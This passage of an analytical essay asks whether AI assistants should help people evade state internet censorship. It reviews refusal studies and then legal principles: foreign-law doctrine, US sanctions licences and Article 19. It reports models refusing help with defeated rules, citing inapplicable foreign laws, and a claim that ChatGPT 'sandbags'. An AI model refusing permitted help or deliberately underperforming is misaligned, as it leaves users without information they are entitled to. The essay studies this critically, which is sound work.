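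Because the policies don't address this, the student cannot point to a rule that an assistant has broken if it refuses her. A company under pressure from a government could also train its next model to refuse such questions without changing its published policy.

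## What models do when asked to help break a rule

The companies' policies don't settle whether an assistant should help the student in Tehran. There appears to be no published test of how a range of models answer plain questions about VPNs or Tor, so the closest evidence is a study of rule-breaking in general.

In *Blind Refusal*, Pattison, Manuali and Lazar (2026) asked 18 versions of AI models for help with breaking rules, most of them unjust, absurd or made by someone with no right to make them. The models gave usable help with breaking such rules 24.6% of the time, against 4.2% for rules that deserve obedience. So they distinguish between good and bad rules, but refuse most requests to break either kind. The researchers use "blind refusal" to mean refusing to help break a rule without considering whether it deserves obedience.

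### How the study worked

Pattison and colleagues began with the reasons why a rule might not deserve obedience, which they took from political philosophy and from complaints on online forums. They sorted these into four families:

- The authority has no right to make the rule.
- The content of the rule is indefensible.
- The authority applies a reasonable rule unfairly.
- The rule is good and fairly applied, but this person has a compelling reason to break it.

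They call a rule in any of these situations "defeated". A fifth family contains control cases, in which somebody without a good excuse wants to evade a good rule, such as a fire limit on how many people may enter a building. The researchers combined the five families with 19 kinds of authority, from national governments and armies to landlords, churches and housing associations, leaving out seven combinations that made little sense.

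Google's Gemini 3 Pro wrote 1,290 requests to fill this grid, 209 of them control cases. Each is an informal message of 50 to 200 words in which a user describes a situation and asks how to do the forbidden thing. In earlier versions of the dataset, many users asked for help with a complaint or an appeal, which any model will give, so the researchers excluded such requests.

Two automated filters, both AI models with written instructions, could reject a request. The first checked whether the request was a fair test. It had to contain enough facts to judge the rule, be something a real person could send, and involve a method of breaking the rule that gave the tested model no separate reason to refuse. Any request that involved forgery failed, however bad the rule. The second filter checked whether a politically moderate person would immediately agree that the rule was unjust. A ban on vegetable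 gardens in front yards failed because a reasonable neighbour could defend it. A third filter only labelled requests, marking them "dual-use" if a full answer would contain knowledge that would be dangerous if other people had it. Two human reviewers each approved 98% of a sample of 200 finished requests.

The models received the requests with no other instructions. GPT-5.4 then graded the answers without being told which model had written them. An answer counted as help only if it enabled the user to do what they had asked about. Every other answer was either a hard refusal, meaning a brief no, or a deflection, which might offer sympathy, general information or a lawful alternative. The headline figures count both as refusals, so they would include an assistant that declined to explain VPNs to the student but offered to summarise the foreign press for her.

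The judge also recorded whether each answer considered what was wrong with the rule, and whether it mentioned some harm apart from the rule-breaking. Two people checked 200 of its judgements. They agreed with it almost perfectly on whether the model had helped (0.89 and 0.93 on Cohen's kappa, where 1 is full agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance). Agreement on the other two points was only 0.50 to 0.59, because the judge often marked them as present when the people did not. The figures for help are therefore much more reliable than those for how models reasoned.

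### How often the models helped

The models helped most, 32.9% of the time, when the authority had no right to make the rule. They helped least, 22.7% of the time, when the rule was good but the user had a strong reason to break it. In the other two families of cases, they helped about 24% of the time.

This order suggests that models give less weight to a rule when its maker lacks authority. But the families may also differ in what users ask for. Requests about illegitimate authorities might get more help only because they involve fewer dangerous techniques, and the paper does not break down its results in a way that would rule this out.

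Models are clearly less likely to help when a request involves danger. The third filter labelled about 56% of the requests about defeated rules as dual-use, and models helped with only 12.0% of those, compared with 40.4% of the rest. They still refused 59.6% of the requests that needed no dangerous knowledge, even though these concerned rules that, by design, hardly anybody would defend.

Many models acknowledged a rule's defects and still refused to help. According to the judge, 57.5% of the answers about defeated rules considered the rule's defects, compared with 4.5% in the control cases. Among the refusals alone, the share was 56.5%. Pattison and colleagues conclude that models can often recognise a bad rule, but that recognising it doesn't lead them to help. The true shares are probably lower, because the judge tended to overcount engagement.

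Fewer of these answers were "blind refusals" than the headline suggests. Averaging the paper's figures for the 18 versions shows that about 14% of answers about defeated rules were refusals that neither considered the rule nor mentioned a separate harm. The researchers think this kind of count is too low, because the judge was also generous in crediting models with naming a harm. Even so, some refusals gave reasons. In one exchange, an emergency doctor asks how to create shadow records to treat patients without entering their immigration status in a system that reports to the authorities. Claude Sonnet 4.6 declines, partly because duplicate records can hide allergies and lead to medication errors. That can be a fair concern even if the doctor is right about the rule.

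### Differences between models

A model that answered every request would score very well on defeated rules, so a better measure subtracts its rate of helping people break good rules from its rate for defeated ones. The table shows this gap for nine of the 18 versions, along with each one's rate for illegitimate authorities and for defeated rules without dual-use content. All figures are percentages except the gap, which is in percentage points and calculated from unrounded rates.

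| Model | Help, control cases | Help, defeated rules | Gap | Help, illegitimate authority | Help, defeated rules without dual-use content |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Grok 4 Fast | 5.3 | 41.1 | 35.8 | 55.5 | 62.2 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 3.8 | 38.8 | 34.9 | 57.8 | 64.3 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 2.9 | 33.1 | 30.2 | 53.9 | 50.2 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 1.0 | 27.9 | 26.9 | 40.9 | 42.9 |
| Grok 4 | 33.5 | 58.0 | 24.5 | 70.3 | 83.3 |
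| GLM-5 | 3.3 | 26.0 | 22.6 | 38.3 | 44.7 |
| Qwen 3.5 Plus | 0.5 | 13.1 | 12.6 | 18.8 | 24.6 |
| GPT-5.4, with reasoning | 0.0 | 9.7 | 9.7 | 17.2 | 18.8 |
| GPT-5.4 mini, without reasoning | 0.5 | 7.7 | 7.2 | 7.0 | 15.9 |

Grok 4, from Elon Musk's company xAI, helped most often with defeated rules, but it also helped in a third of the control cases. Its gap of 24.5 points is smaller than those of both Claude models, so its high rate mostly reflects a greater willingness to help with anything. Its gap is still more than twice that of GPT-5.4, so Pattison and colleagues' data don't support their claim that Grok 4 does not distinguish just rules from unjust ones. Grok 4 Fast, also from xAI, has the widest gap of all 18 models.

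OpenAI's models were the strictest. The five versions of GPT-5.4 helped with 7.7% to 10.8% of requests about defeated rules, and reasoning before answering made no real difference. The wide reading of "illicit" in OpenAI's Model Spec would produce roughly this result, since every user in the study mentions a rule and asks how to get round it. The match is only suggestive, because many of the rules came from employers, landlords and clubs, and breaking those is often legal. GPT-5.4 seems to have been cautious about rule-breaking in general, not just crime.

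In *Blind Refusal*, a Philosophy of Computing newsletter post about the study, Pattison and Lazar also write that Claude and Gemini often think through whether a request is valid, while ChatGPT "sandbags". The study's figures fit this description of Claude, which considered the rule's defects in about 70% of all its answers, but not of Gemini. Gemini 3.1 Pro helped more than GPT-5.4 with reasoning, but considered the rule's defects in only 32% of its answers, compared with 57% for GPT-5.4.

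### What the study shows about VPNs

Internet censorship does appear in the study. The paper opens with a journalist under an authoritarian government who sent the same request to two models. One model answered it and the other refused. An exchange in the appendix, apparently from the same case, gives the details. A new law makes it a crime to criticise the president's economic policy. The journalist has a report on a bribery scandal, but the national firewall is blocking uploads to foreign servers and an ordinary VPN would not connect. The journalist asks how to configure a disguised connection that the firewall's inspection equipment will not detect.

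Qwen 3.5 Plus, a model from the Chinese company Alibaba, refused on the grounds that it could not help anyone get past "network security controls". It treated the censor's filter much like a bank's security system. It did address the danger to the journalist, warning that trying to get round state monitoring without expert help could make detection more likely.

One request with two different answers cannot show how often models help with circumvention. The paper by Pattison and colleagues gives no separate result for requests about firewalls and blocked sites, but the data is online, so anyone could pick out those requests and count the answers. There are probably few such requests, since only 128 of the 1,290 concern an illegitimate authority, and 24 of those involve a national government. A few more may be in other families, such as the one for rules with indefensible content.

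The category of illegitimate authority also includes some elected governments. In the journalist's case, voters had elected the president. The researchers' definitions classify a bad law from an elected government as a problem of content, but list censorship by an elected government as a type of illegitimate authority. The student's situation is closer to another of their examples, in which a citizen wants to use the internet despite a ban by an unelected religious council. The 32.9% figure covers both situations, as well as one in which a flight attendant orders a passenger to delete photographs.

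The dual-use filter's instructions list VPN use, privacy tools and encryption as public and harmless knowledge that should not trigger the label, but they also list "surveillance circumvention" as a kind of dangerous cybersecurity knowledge. The filter would probably not have labelled the student's request, but it could well have labelled the journalist's. The researchers warn that the filter may label too many requests, and that cybersecurity is one of the two areas behind its high rate. If so, some ordinary requests about censorship are among those that models helped with only 12.0% of the time, and the cleaner figure of 40.4% excludes them.

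The study likely understates how often models would help the student, because it favours difficult requests. According to the instructions for the first filter, mild evasion would leave nothing to measure. "How do I set up a VPN?" mentions no rule at all, so it could not have been in the dataset. The filter would also have rejected a request for an ordinary VPN from a user in Moscow, because it excludes requests where the user is not actually breaking a rule. "VPNs are banned here, how do I get one?" is closer to the study's requests, but it is far shorter and asks for a common consumer product. Many of the study's users want to disable a tracking device, alter a database or loop a security camera, and models are probably less reluctant to name the features of a good VPN than to help with those.

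Kim, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Security and Privacy Prompts in the Wild*, collected security questions that people had put to chatbots and tested five models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, on 270 of them. They scored each answer against a checklist of what a good answer should contain. One user, in a case closer to the student's, asked how to unblock websites on a school Chromebook. Giving a workaround counted as a fault, and Meta's Llama 4 sometimes gave one. The three AI judges disagreed on how often, counting one, three and five bad answers in ten attempts.

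The same technique may get a pupil past a school's filter and the student past Iran's. A company that trained its model to do well on checklists like these would teach it to refuse such requests, unless the model also learned to consider who runs the filter and why. Qwen's answer to the journalist shows how that can go wrong.

### Political criticism as a comparison

In March 2026 the Oversight Board, which reviews Meta's decisions on social media content, tested how willing ten models from six companies were to criticise governments. The Board's *Are LLMs Stifling Political Speech?* reports that, when asked for a protest flyer or a satirical poem, the models refused 14% of requests about places where people may freely criticise the authorities and 34% of requests about places that punish it. The higher refusal rate for places that punish criticism is not what one might expect if models made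 an exception for people living under censorship.

The restrictive countries were Cambodia, China, Saudi Arabia, Thailand and Turkey, and the permissive places were Chile, Japan, Taiwan, Britain and the United States. The researchers sent every request in English from an Australian internet address, so the restrictive laws did not apply to the user. They also told the models to follow instructions exactly and switched off their cloud services' extra content filters, which should both have made refusals rarer.

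Models varied widely around the average. Gemini 3 Flash and Grok 4 Fast never refused, and GPT-5.2 refused about equally for both groups, at 23% and 24%. Refusal rates rose between the first group and the second from 1% to 30% for Gemini 3 Pro, from 0% to 30% for Llama 4 Maverick and from 16% to 59% for Claude Sonnet 4. Some models cited the foreign law. Gemini 3 Pro, for example, said it could not break Thailand's ban on insulting the king, although the ban does not apply in Australia.

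The Oversight Board's test covered advocacy rather than facilitation and did not include Iran or Russia, but it is a reason not to assume that a repressive law makes a model more willing to help. In the study by Pattison and colleagues, users explained what was wrong with the rule in up to 200 words. The Oversight Board's prompts only named a king or a government, which the model may associate with danger and illegality as much as with injustice. A student who writes only that VPNs are banned gives the model just as little context, and could get a more cautious answer than if she had explained that she wants to read a newspaper.

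But the law may not cause the refusals. Taiwan protects free speech, yet it had the fifth-highest refusal rate of the ten places, and the two Claude models were especially reluctant to criticise its leaders. That looks more like caution about a sensitive subject than compliance with a censorship law. Models may also refuse out of concern for the user. Among answers saying that people should not protest, 57% mentioned risk when the government was restrictive, compared with 12% when it was permissive. The same concern might lead a model to warn the student about arrest or to refuse to help her at all.

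### Chinese and Russian models

A Chinese or Russian company has legal reasons to make its model refuse questions about getting past internet censorship. No one appears to have published a count of how these models answer such questions, but their behaviour on other political subjects gives some idea.

Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears*, tested ten models, including newer ones such as GPT-5.5, Qwen3.8 Max and Kimi K2.6. They wrote requests for help with lawful, peaceful political activity and changed only the place names and the word for the government, so that the same request concerned China, a foreign democracy or an invented country. The Chinese models refused substantially more often when the request was about China. They also objected more to organising people than to criticising the government, even when the organisers supported the government.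 When asked in Chinese, they tended to evade requests that they refused in English.

By that pattern, a Chinese model should be more willing to explain how to get past Iran's filters than how to get past China's. Someone who only wants to read a foreign newspaper isn't organising anyone, which might make the model more willing to help. But the Chinese models in the experiment also refused some requests that involved plain criticism and no organising, so a student in Chengdu probably wouldn't get much help.

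Results for Chinese models also depend on how the researcher reaches them. In *Blind Refusal*, the Qwen models helped with 9% to 15% of requests about defeated rules and the two GLM models with 26% to 27%. Pattison and colleagues reached every model through OpenRouter, an American service that passes requests on to many providers. *Can Open-Weight Models Compete on Financial Text Comprehension?* (2026) explains why the route matters. Its tests had nothing to do with dissent, yet all three DeepSeek models refused the same five questions about a Chinese liquor company whose annual report quotes a speech by Xi Jinping. Kimi K2.6 answered all 20 sensitive questions in a set sent through one intermediary, but this does not show that the company's own service would have allowed them. Someone using a Chinese company's app in China may therefore encounter filters that foreign researchers do not.

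The evidence for Russia is older and more limited. *What Large Language Models Do Not Talk About* (2025) covers questions about political figures. GigaChat and YandexGPT, the two main Russian assistants, refused very often in Russian, most often when asked about people born in Russia, and sometimes gave ready-made replies. Some of these refusals were probably not censorship, because the count included answers stating that the model did not know the person. Russia's ban on advertising VPNs gives the companies behind both assistants another reason to avoid the subject of VPNs.

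### How common the exception is

Some assistants help people get past censorship, but the evidence doesn't show that they commonly do so once a user has said it is forbidden. When a request involved an illegitimate authority, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Opus 4.6 and both Grok models helped more than half the time, while GPT-5.4 and Qwen 3.5 Plus refused more than four times out of five. ChatGPT and Claude users could therefore reasonably form opposite impressions of what AI assistants do.

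Most Western models probably answer a plain question about setting up a VPN, because it reveals no forbidden purpose and the same information is on every VPN company's website. This is an inference from the policies and from how the researchers classified VPN knowledge, and nobody seems to have measured it. At the other extreme, some models will treat a request for a connection that the censor's equipment cannot detect as a request for help with hacking.

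There is stronger evidence for the other half of the exception, that assistants refuse most help with law-breaking. In *Blind Refusal*, no model except Grok 4 helped in more than 10% of the control cases. However, the models also helped some people evade unfair landlords, absurd workplace rules and unjust laws that had nothing to do with the internet. A model may explain a VPN to the student because it generally gives bad rules less weight, rather than because it has a special rule about censorship.

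All these results will age quickly. Pattison and colleagues tested models that were current in early 2026, and nobody seems to have published a repeat of their test on later ones. In their newsletter post, Pattison and Lazar mention a follow-up in which users ask for help against authoritarian measures. They report that models were again too deferential, but give no figures.

A direct test would not be hard to run. Researchers could use the method of Liu and colleagues to ask the student's two questions, with and without the ban, about Iran, China, Russia and an invented country. They would need to ask in Persian, Chinese and Russian as well as English, and to include a control case, such as a man who wants a VPN to get round a court order barring him from his former wife's accounts. If a model helped the student but refused the man, it would be responding to more than the word "VPN".

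## Whose law an AI company has to respect

OpenAI and Anthropic are American companies, and Iran's decree on VPNs is not American law. This suggests a simple argument for helping the student in Tehran based on the foreign-law principle, under which an assistant may help break a law that the provider's own legal system neither enforces nor respects.

Under this rule, whether an assistant may help depends on where its provider has its headquarters, where the user is, and how the provider's home state regards the law the user wants to break. The assistant refuses to help break the home state's own laws, and it may help break a foreign law only if the home state gives that law no weight. The student lives under Iranian law, and the United States openly opposes Iranian censorship, so an American assistant may help her.

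The answer depends almost entirely on what "respects" means. Countries hardly ever enforce each other's criminal laws, so a principle based only on enforcement would let an American assistant help with a burglary in Toronto.

### The rule in *The Antelope*

The classic statement of the rule on enforcement comes from *The Antelope*, an 1825 U.S. Supreme Court case about a group of Africans from a captured ship, whom the American government was holding. Spanish and Portuguese consuls demanded them as slaves, and the Africans insisted on their freedom. The sentence that later courts quote most from the case is "The courts of no country execute the penal laws of another." Chief Justice John Marshall based it on the equality of nations, reasoning that each nation makes laws that bind only itself.

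Marshall's sentence, which on its own seems to favour the student and anyone in California who advises her, was about a foreign ban on slave trading. He was explaining why an American court had to return a captured slave ship even if the ship's own country had outlawed the trade. He accepted that the trade was contrary to natural law, but still held that an American court could not punish it on another country's behalf.

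So a court that declines to enforce a foreign law is not judging that law to be bad. American courts would not enforce Iran's decree on VPNs, but they would not enforce its law against murder either.

### Why helping is different from not enforcing

If Iran fined the student and she later moved to Ohio, an American court would not collect the fine. The court would be staying out of the matter, whereas an assistant that explains VPNs to her in Tehran takes part in it, because she may need the explanation to get past the filter. A country can refuse to collect another country's fines and still punish its own residents for helping people break the other country's laws.

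The United States did this in *Pasquantino v. United States* (2005). From New York, Carl and David Pasquantino ordered liquor by telephone from discount shops in Maryland. Their drivers hid it in vehicles and took it into Canada without paying the import taxes, which were about twice the price of the liquor. The brothers argued that American courts do not enforce foreign tax laws, a rule that courts had long derived from Marshall's sentence. The U.S. Supreme Court upheld their wire fraud convictions by five votes to four, reasoning that the United States was punishing a fraud committed on its own soil and that Canada's right to the tax was a form of property.

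An American assistant therefore has a reason under American law to refuse to help a liquor smuggler evade Canadian tax. The same reasoning probably doesn't apply to the student. The court distinguished a government's financial interests from "purely regulatory" ones, such as deciding who may have a licence for video poker. Iran's interest in what she reads is regulatory, and she takes no money from anyone by reading it.

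English judges have given foreign laws a weaker kind of respect. The Court of Appeal's *Regazzoni v. K. C. Sethia (1944) Ltd* (1956) concerned a contract to ship jute bags from India to a European port for resale in South Africa, to which India had banned exports. The judges refused to enforce the contract, and held that recognising India's ban was not the same as enforcing it. A case note, *Regazzoni v KC Sethia (1994) Ltd*, quotes Lord Justice Denning as saying that people who agree to "break the laws of a friendly country", or to help someone else do so, cannot ask the court to enforce their agreement.

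In older English cases, a "friendly" country usually meant one with which Britain was at peace, even if relations were bad. China and Russia would qualify. But the rule only stops a court from enforcing certain contracts, and does not make it an offence to tell someone in either country how a VPN works.

### American licences for tools in Iran

The United States treats Iran's internet filters very differently from Canada's liquor tax. It has arranged its own law to let companies help Iranians get past the filters.

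American sanctions forbid most trade with Iran, and without an exception they would cover much of the software that Iranians use to get online. The Treasury makes exceptions through general licences, which anyone who meets the terms can use without applying. General License D-2, of September 2022, covered anti-censorship tools and VPN software, according to the Treasury's announcement. It also dropped a requirement to verify that communications were "personal", so a company supplying the student with a VPN no longer had to check whether she was writing to her family or to a newspaper.

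The Treasury's Office of Foreign Assets Control (OFAC) replaced D-2 on 17 May 2024 by moving its terms, with some changes, into the sanctions regulations, though people still cite D-2. OFAC (2024) describes the purpose of D-2 as helping ordinary Iranians "resist repressive internet censorship and surveillance tools". In a separate answer, OFAC (2024) confirmed that everything D-2 had allowed was still allowed.

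OFAC also left this permission in place when it withdrew other exceptions to the sanctions in August and September 2026. *Suspension of Certain Iranian Transactions and Sanctions Regulations General Licenses* (2026) lists the withdrawn exceptions, which include those for academic exchanges, sport, personal remittances and aircraft safety, but not the section on communications. An American company can therefore still give the student a VPN, although an American university can no longer use the licence for academic exchanges to teach her.

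A licence only lifts an American ban. It doesn't oblige a company to serve Iranians, and it can't make VPN use lawful in Iran. Still, the US government said it wanted to help people resist censorship, which suggests that it does more than tolerate circumvention.

### American money for circumvention

The government also pays for the tools. Much of the money goes through the Open Technology Fund, a non-profit organisation. In 2021 Congress gave it a statutory mission to promote access to uncensored information in repressive countries, including through software that gets past censorship. *Renewing Support for the Open Technology Fund* (Hogg, 2026) cites a government report that tools the fund supported had as many as 46 million monthly users in the 2024 fiscal year. The fund puts the average cost at seven cents per user per month. These figures may be generous, because they come from the fund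 and the agency that finances it, and Hogg, a think-tank fellow, was asking Congress for a larger budget.

In a January 2026 letter, two Republican and two Democratic senators wrote that administrations of both parties had invested in VPNs and similar tools for Iranians for over two decades (Office of Senator James Lankford, 2026). Congress had authorised $15 million a year for the fund's work on Iran in fiscal years 2025 and 2026.

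Funding has been much less reliable than the policy. The Trump administration cut money for VPNs in Iran in 2025, according to *Trump administration under pressure to restore funding to groups supporting internet freedom* (Atwood and Hansler, 2026). A group that had brought about 200 Starlink terminals into the country during the 2022 protests also lost its funding.

The fund had to go to court to get its budget, in a case documented in the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Open Technology Fund v. Lake*. The US Agency for Global Media, which passes on the money, terminated the fund's grant in March 2025, reversed itself just before a hearing, and then withheld the payments for April, May and June. Judge Royce Lamberth ordered the agency to pay in June and again in November. In March 2026 he ruled that the agency had broken the law and that the fund must receive $43.5 million, according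 to Bloomberg Government's *Open Technology Prevails in Dispute With US Media Agency* (2026). By late July the fund had received its full 2025 appropriation. Congress gave it $40.5 million for 2026, but the administration's budget plan for 2027 does not guarantee any organisation its earlier level of funding.

During the unrest of early 2026, demand for VPN access in Iran rose to about 25 million users, but the fund could pay for only 7.5 million, according to Hindustan Times' *US is struggling over funding for VPN access in Iran. Here's why*. The State Department found an extra $10 million, and officials then argued over how to transfer it. The fund has to pay partly because sanctions prevent Iranians from buying these services directly.

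These disputes were about money and control of an agency. Even the officials who held up payments did not argue that Iran's filters deserved respect, so the American position on Iranian censorship stayed the same throughout as far as the foreign-law principle is concerned.

### Companies that obeyed the local government

American technology companies have often obeyed the same kind of censorship law that their government pays people to evade.

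In 2004 Shi Tao, a journalist in Hunan, China, used a Yahoo email account to send a foreign website his notes on an official order telling journalists how to handle the fifteenth anniversary of the Tiananmen Square killings. Yahoo's Chinese operation gave the authorities information about the account, and in 2005 a court sentenced him to ten years in prison for leaking state secrets. Yahoo said it had to follow the law of the countries where it did business. At a congressional hearing in 2007, its chief executive, Jerry Yang, apologised to Shi's mother.

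Google also accepted Chinese rules at first, and opened a censored search engine for mainland China in 2006. In January 2010 it disclosed a cyberattack from China whose targets included the email accounts of human rights activists, and said it would stop censoring results. Two months later it began sending mainland users to its uncensored site in Hong Kong. Google no longer censored results, but the Great Firewall still blocked forbidden searches, so mainland users gained little.

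Apple's removal of VPN apps in Russia is the closest of these cases to the student's. Human Rights Watch reports that nearly 60% of the apps Apple removed worldwide at governments' request in 2025 were removed for Russia. These 1,213 apps included 468 "utility" apps, a category that contains VPNs. In March 2026 Apple removed several other popular VPN apps there. GreatFire, a campaign group that was launching its own VPN at the time, says Apple's Chinese store has no VPN apps at all.

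Apple told Human Rights Watch that it must follow the law everywhere it operates, "even where we may disagree with a country's laws". It added that if it refused, Russia might shut down the App Store, which Russians use to get information. This argument is serious because an app store without VPNs may still carry a foreign newspaper's app. But it looked weaker by July, when Apple and Google both appeared to face blocking in Russia, even though Apple had complied with the removal orders and Google had resisted some of them.

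Each of these companies had something in the country that the government could take away, such as local staff, a licence or a large business. OpenAI and Anthropic had much less to lose, since as of 2025 neither offered its assistant in China, Iran or Russia. This suggests that the principle should also take into account a company's presence in a country. OpenAI's Model Spec is consistent with this, since it has local deployments follow local law.

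Including a company's presence in a country makes the principle a more accurate description of what companies do, but harder to defend as a moral rule. If an AI company opened a Moscow office, its assistant might have to stop recommending VPNs to Russians, even though their reasons for wanting them hadn't changed. The principle also can't show that Apple did wrong, because it permits companies to help in some cases but never requires them to.

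### How well the principle fits

The principle explains the main pattern. An American assistant can help the student because she would be breaking only a law that the United States opposes. It refuses to help an American hide income from the tax office because that would break the law of the company's own country. This explanation does not depend on whether tax is more just than censorship.

That simplicity is useful to a company. A California firm that judged whether every country's laws were just would take on a large and rather presumptuous job, and would often get it wrong. Under the foreign-law principle, it can follow the judgement of an elected government instead. The justices in *Pasquantino* did something similar when they assumed that the executive had considered the effect on relations with Canada before choosing to prosecute.

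The foreign-law principle is less consistent with how models behave. In the Oversight Board's test, one model cited Thailand's law on insulting the king to a user in Australia. An assistant that followed the principle would have ignored that law unless the United States respected it. The models in *Blind Refusal* also helped some people get round landlords and employers, and the provider's home country makes no difference to those requests. So the principle may better explain why companies are comfortable with the exception than how their models decide.

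An AI company also has to consider each law separately. American hostility to Iran's government does not make it acceptable to help people break every Iranian law. A merchant in Tehran who evades tax withholds money that partly pays for schools and hospitals. Iran's right to collect tax looks much like Canada's, and Congress has not funded anyone to help people evade Iranian tax.

The table applies the principle to six requests.

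| Provider's home | Request | Home state's view of the law | Result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| United States | A student in Tehran wants a VPN | Licenses and funds ways around it | May help |
| United States | An American wants to hide income from the tax office | It is the home state's own law | Refuses |
| United States | A smuggler wants to avoid Canada's liquor tax | Punishes such schemes as fraud | Refuses |
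| United States | A German wants to read posts blocked as hate speech | The administration opposes it | Unclear |
| China | A student in Tehran wants a VPN | Runs a similar system itself | Probably refuses |
| China | An American trader wants to hide payments for Iranian oil | Rejects American sanctions on Iran | May help |

### When the home state's view depends on politics

The German case closely resembles a real one. In early 2026 the State Department was preparing freedom.gov, a portal to help people abroad reach blocked material. According to *Freedom.gov*, a report by the German technology news site heise online, that material would include posts that European countries block as hate speech or terrorist propaganda. Sarah Rogers, the official in charge, described the portal to Fox News as "the latest in a long line of efforts" to protect freedoms. The portal had not opened by late September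 2026.

Human Rights Watch's *Trump’s Selective War on Censorship* (2026) argues that the European rules require platforms to deal with illegal content and are not censorship, though it accepts that some criticisms of them are fair. It adds that the same administration had cut funding for groups working against repression elsewhere. One digital rights organisation in South Asia lost 45% of its budget and could guarantee its helpline for people at risk only for the time being.

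If the administration's view determines what the United States respects, an American assistant may help the German user today but might have to refuse after the next election, even if nothing in Germany changes. A company could avoid this by relying only on settled law. The SPEECH Act of 2010, for example, stops American courts from recognising foreign libel judgments that fall short of American protections for speech. But most foreign laws aren't covered by such a statute, so the company would often have to guess.

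Alliances between governments distort the result in the other direction. Turkey is an American ally and has blocked many VPN services since 2016. If Washington kept quiet about this to protect the alliance, a student in Ankara would have a weaker case for help than the student in Tehran, even if both wanted to read the same newspaper, because the principle leaves out their reasons for reading it.

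### A Chinese company with the same principle

A harder problem is that any country's companies could use the principle. Suppose an American oil trader asks a Chinese assistant how to disguise payments for Iranian oil. The Chinese government rejects American sanctions on Iran, and Chinese refineries buy the oil. The foreign-law principle would allow the assistant to help him. The student in Tehran would probably get no help from the same assistant, because China has its own firewall and little reason to object to Iran's filters.

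A company has to obey the courts that can punish it. This gives OpenAI a good reason to refuse to help with American tax fraud, and it gives the Chinese company an equally good reason to obey Chinese courts. The risk of punishment explains why companies in the two countries behave differently, but it doesn't give anyone a reason to prefer one company's answers to the other's.

A better reply is based on democracy. Americans can vote out the people who make their laws, challenge those laws in court and criticise them in print. A company in such a country owes the law some respect even when it disagrees, because it has fair ways to try to change the law. It owes much less respect to a decree from an Iranian council that citizens can't remove or challenge in the administrative court. Under this reply, the two companies are in different positions. An elected Congress gave the president the power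 to impose the sanctions, so the Chinese company has a reason to refuse the trader, whatever its own government thinks of the sanctions.

But accepting this reply means giving up most of the foreign-law principle. If a law deserves respect because citizens had a fair say in it, it doesn't matter whether the law is foreign. Because Germans elect their parliament too, an American company would then have to give Germany's ban on hate speech some weight, even if freedom.gov opened. It would also have to judge for itself which governments have the right to make such rules.

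## The right to seek information across borders

An AI company that would rather not judge foreign governments by its own standards can use a standard that most governments have accepted. Under the human-rights principle, an assistant may help a person exercise an internationally recognised right that a local law violates. The student in Tehran wants to read a foreign newspaper, and international law protects the freedom to seek information. But international law also lets states restrict that freedom for certain purposes, so the principle supports helping her only if Iran's restrictions go beyond what that law allows.

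### Article 19 and the three countries

Article 19(2) of the United Nations' *International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights*, a 1966 treaty, gives everyone the right to "seek, receive and impart information and ideas of all kinds ...", through any medium they choose. The student doesn't have to publish anything to exercise this right, and it covers reading a newspaper in London as much as one in Tehran. Asking how a VPN works is also seeking information, whatever she later reads with it.

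Iran ratified the Covenant on 24 June 1975, according to the treaty record held by the National Security Archive, an American research library. The Shah was then in power, but the Islamic Republic has never withdrawn. Russia is bound because the Soviet Union ratified the treaty in 1973. China signed it on 5 October 1998 but has not ratified it. According to the advocacy group Human Rights in China, the specific provisions therefore don't yet bind China, although a signatory must not defeat the treaty's purpose.

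Kaye (2015), then the UN's independent expert on freedom of expression, counted 168 parties to the Covenant in *Report of the Special Rapporteur* and argued that the treaty often reflects customary law, which binds even states that never joined. The human-rights principle also covers internationally recognised rights, whether or not a particular state has ratified the relevant treaty. If a company counted only ratified treaties, its assistant could help a student in Tehran but not one in Chengdu, and China would benefit from not having ratified the Covenant.

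A government can suspend Article 19 in an emergency that threatens the life of the nation, but it must proclaim the emergency officially, go no further than the situation strictly requires, and immediately inform the other parties to the treaty. Although Iran was at war for part of 2026, it could hardly use this exception to justify its filters on foreign news, since it had them before the war and kept them after the shutdown ended.

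### When a state may restrict the right

Under Article 19(3), a restriction must be provided by law, serve one of a few listed aims, and be necessary for that aim. The UN Human Rights Committee's *General comment No. 34* (2011) explains how to apply this test. The parties elect the Committee's eighteen experts to monitor the treaty. Courts and governments often rely on the Committee's interpretations but don't have to follow them.

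A rule counts as law for this purpose only if it is public, is precise enough for people to know what they may do, and limits officials' discretion. Iran's decree on VPNs is imprecise. The student can learn little from its exception for VPNs that the law permits, and officials contradicted each other about whether it covered ordinary people. Kaye adds that such restrictions should go through the regular legislative process and that a court or another independent body should supervise their use. The decree meets neither condition, because a council issued it and the administrative court can't review it.

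Iran could repair these defects by passing a clear statute, so the rest of the test matters more. A restriction must aim to protect other people's rights or reputations, national security, public order, or public health or morals. Iran would probably cite security and morals, but the Committee limits the use of both. Restrictions that protect morals can't rest on a single religious or philosophical tradition, and a state may not use security laws to withhold information of public interest that doesn't harm security.

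Necessity is the hardest requirement to meet. The government must identify a specific threat and show a direct and immediate connection between that threat and the expression it restricts. The restriction must also be the least intrusive one that would work and proportionate to the interest it protects. The Committee concludes that restrictions should generally target specific content, and that a state may never ban a site merely because it criticises the government.

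Iran's filters can't pick out one article on an encrypted site, so Iran can argue that blocking the whole newspaper may be the least intrusive option available. But proportionality also depends on how much harm the block does. Iran would need to show a very serious threat to justify suppressing everything a newspaper publishes because of one article, and it would have to do so for each newspaper it blocks.

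A ban on VPNs is harder still to justify, because it affects every user whatever they read. Kaye concludes that blanket prohibitions on encryption and anonymity tools are neither necessary nor proportionate. He says a VPN or Tor may be the only way to get information where censorship is widespread. He objects to China, Russia and Iran interfering with Tor, and to states penalising people who produce or distribute such tools. A special rapporteur's report is not binding either, but this one addresses the student's request more directly than any other statement by a UN expert.

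A narrower block can pass the test. Suppose an Iranian court, applying a published statute, orders providers to block a site that sells passwords and bank details stolen from Iranians. The order protects other people's privacy, which is also a right under the Covenant, and suppresses little else. The human-rights principle doesn't justify helping a user reach that site, even though the same government runs the filter. But a VPN that gives access to the newspaper will also give access to this site. An assistant that followed the principle could explain VPNs in general but refuse to help a user who says he wants to buy stolen passwords.

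### *Engels v. Russia*

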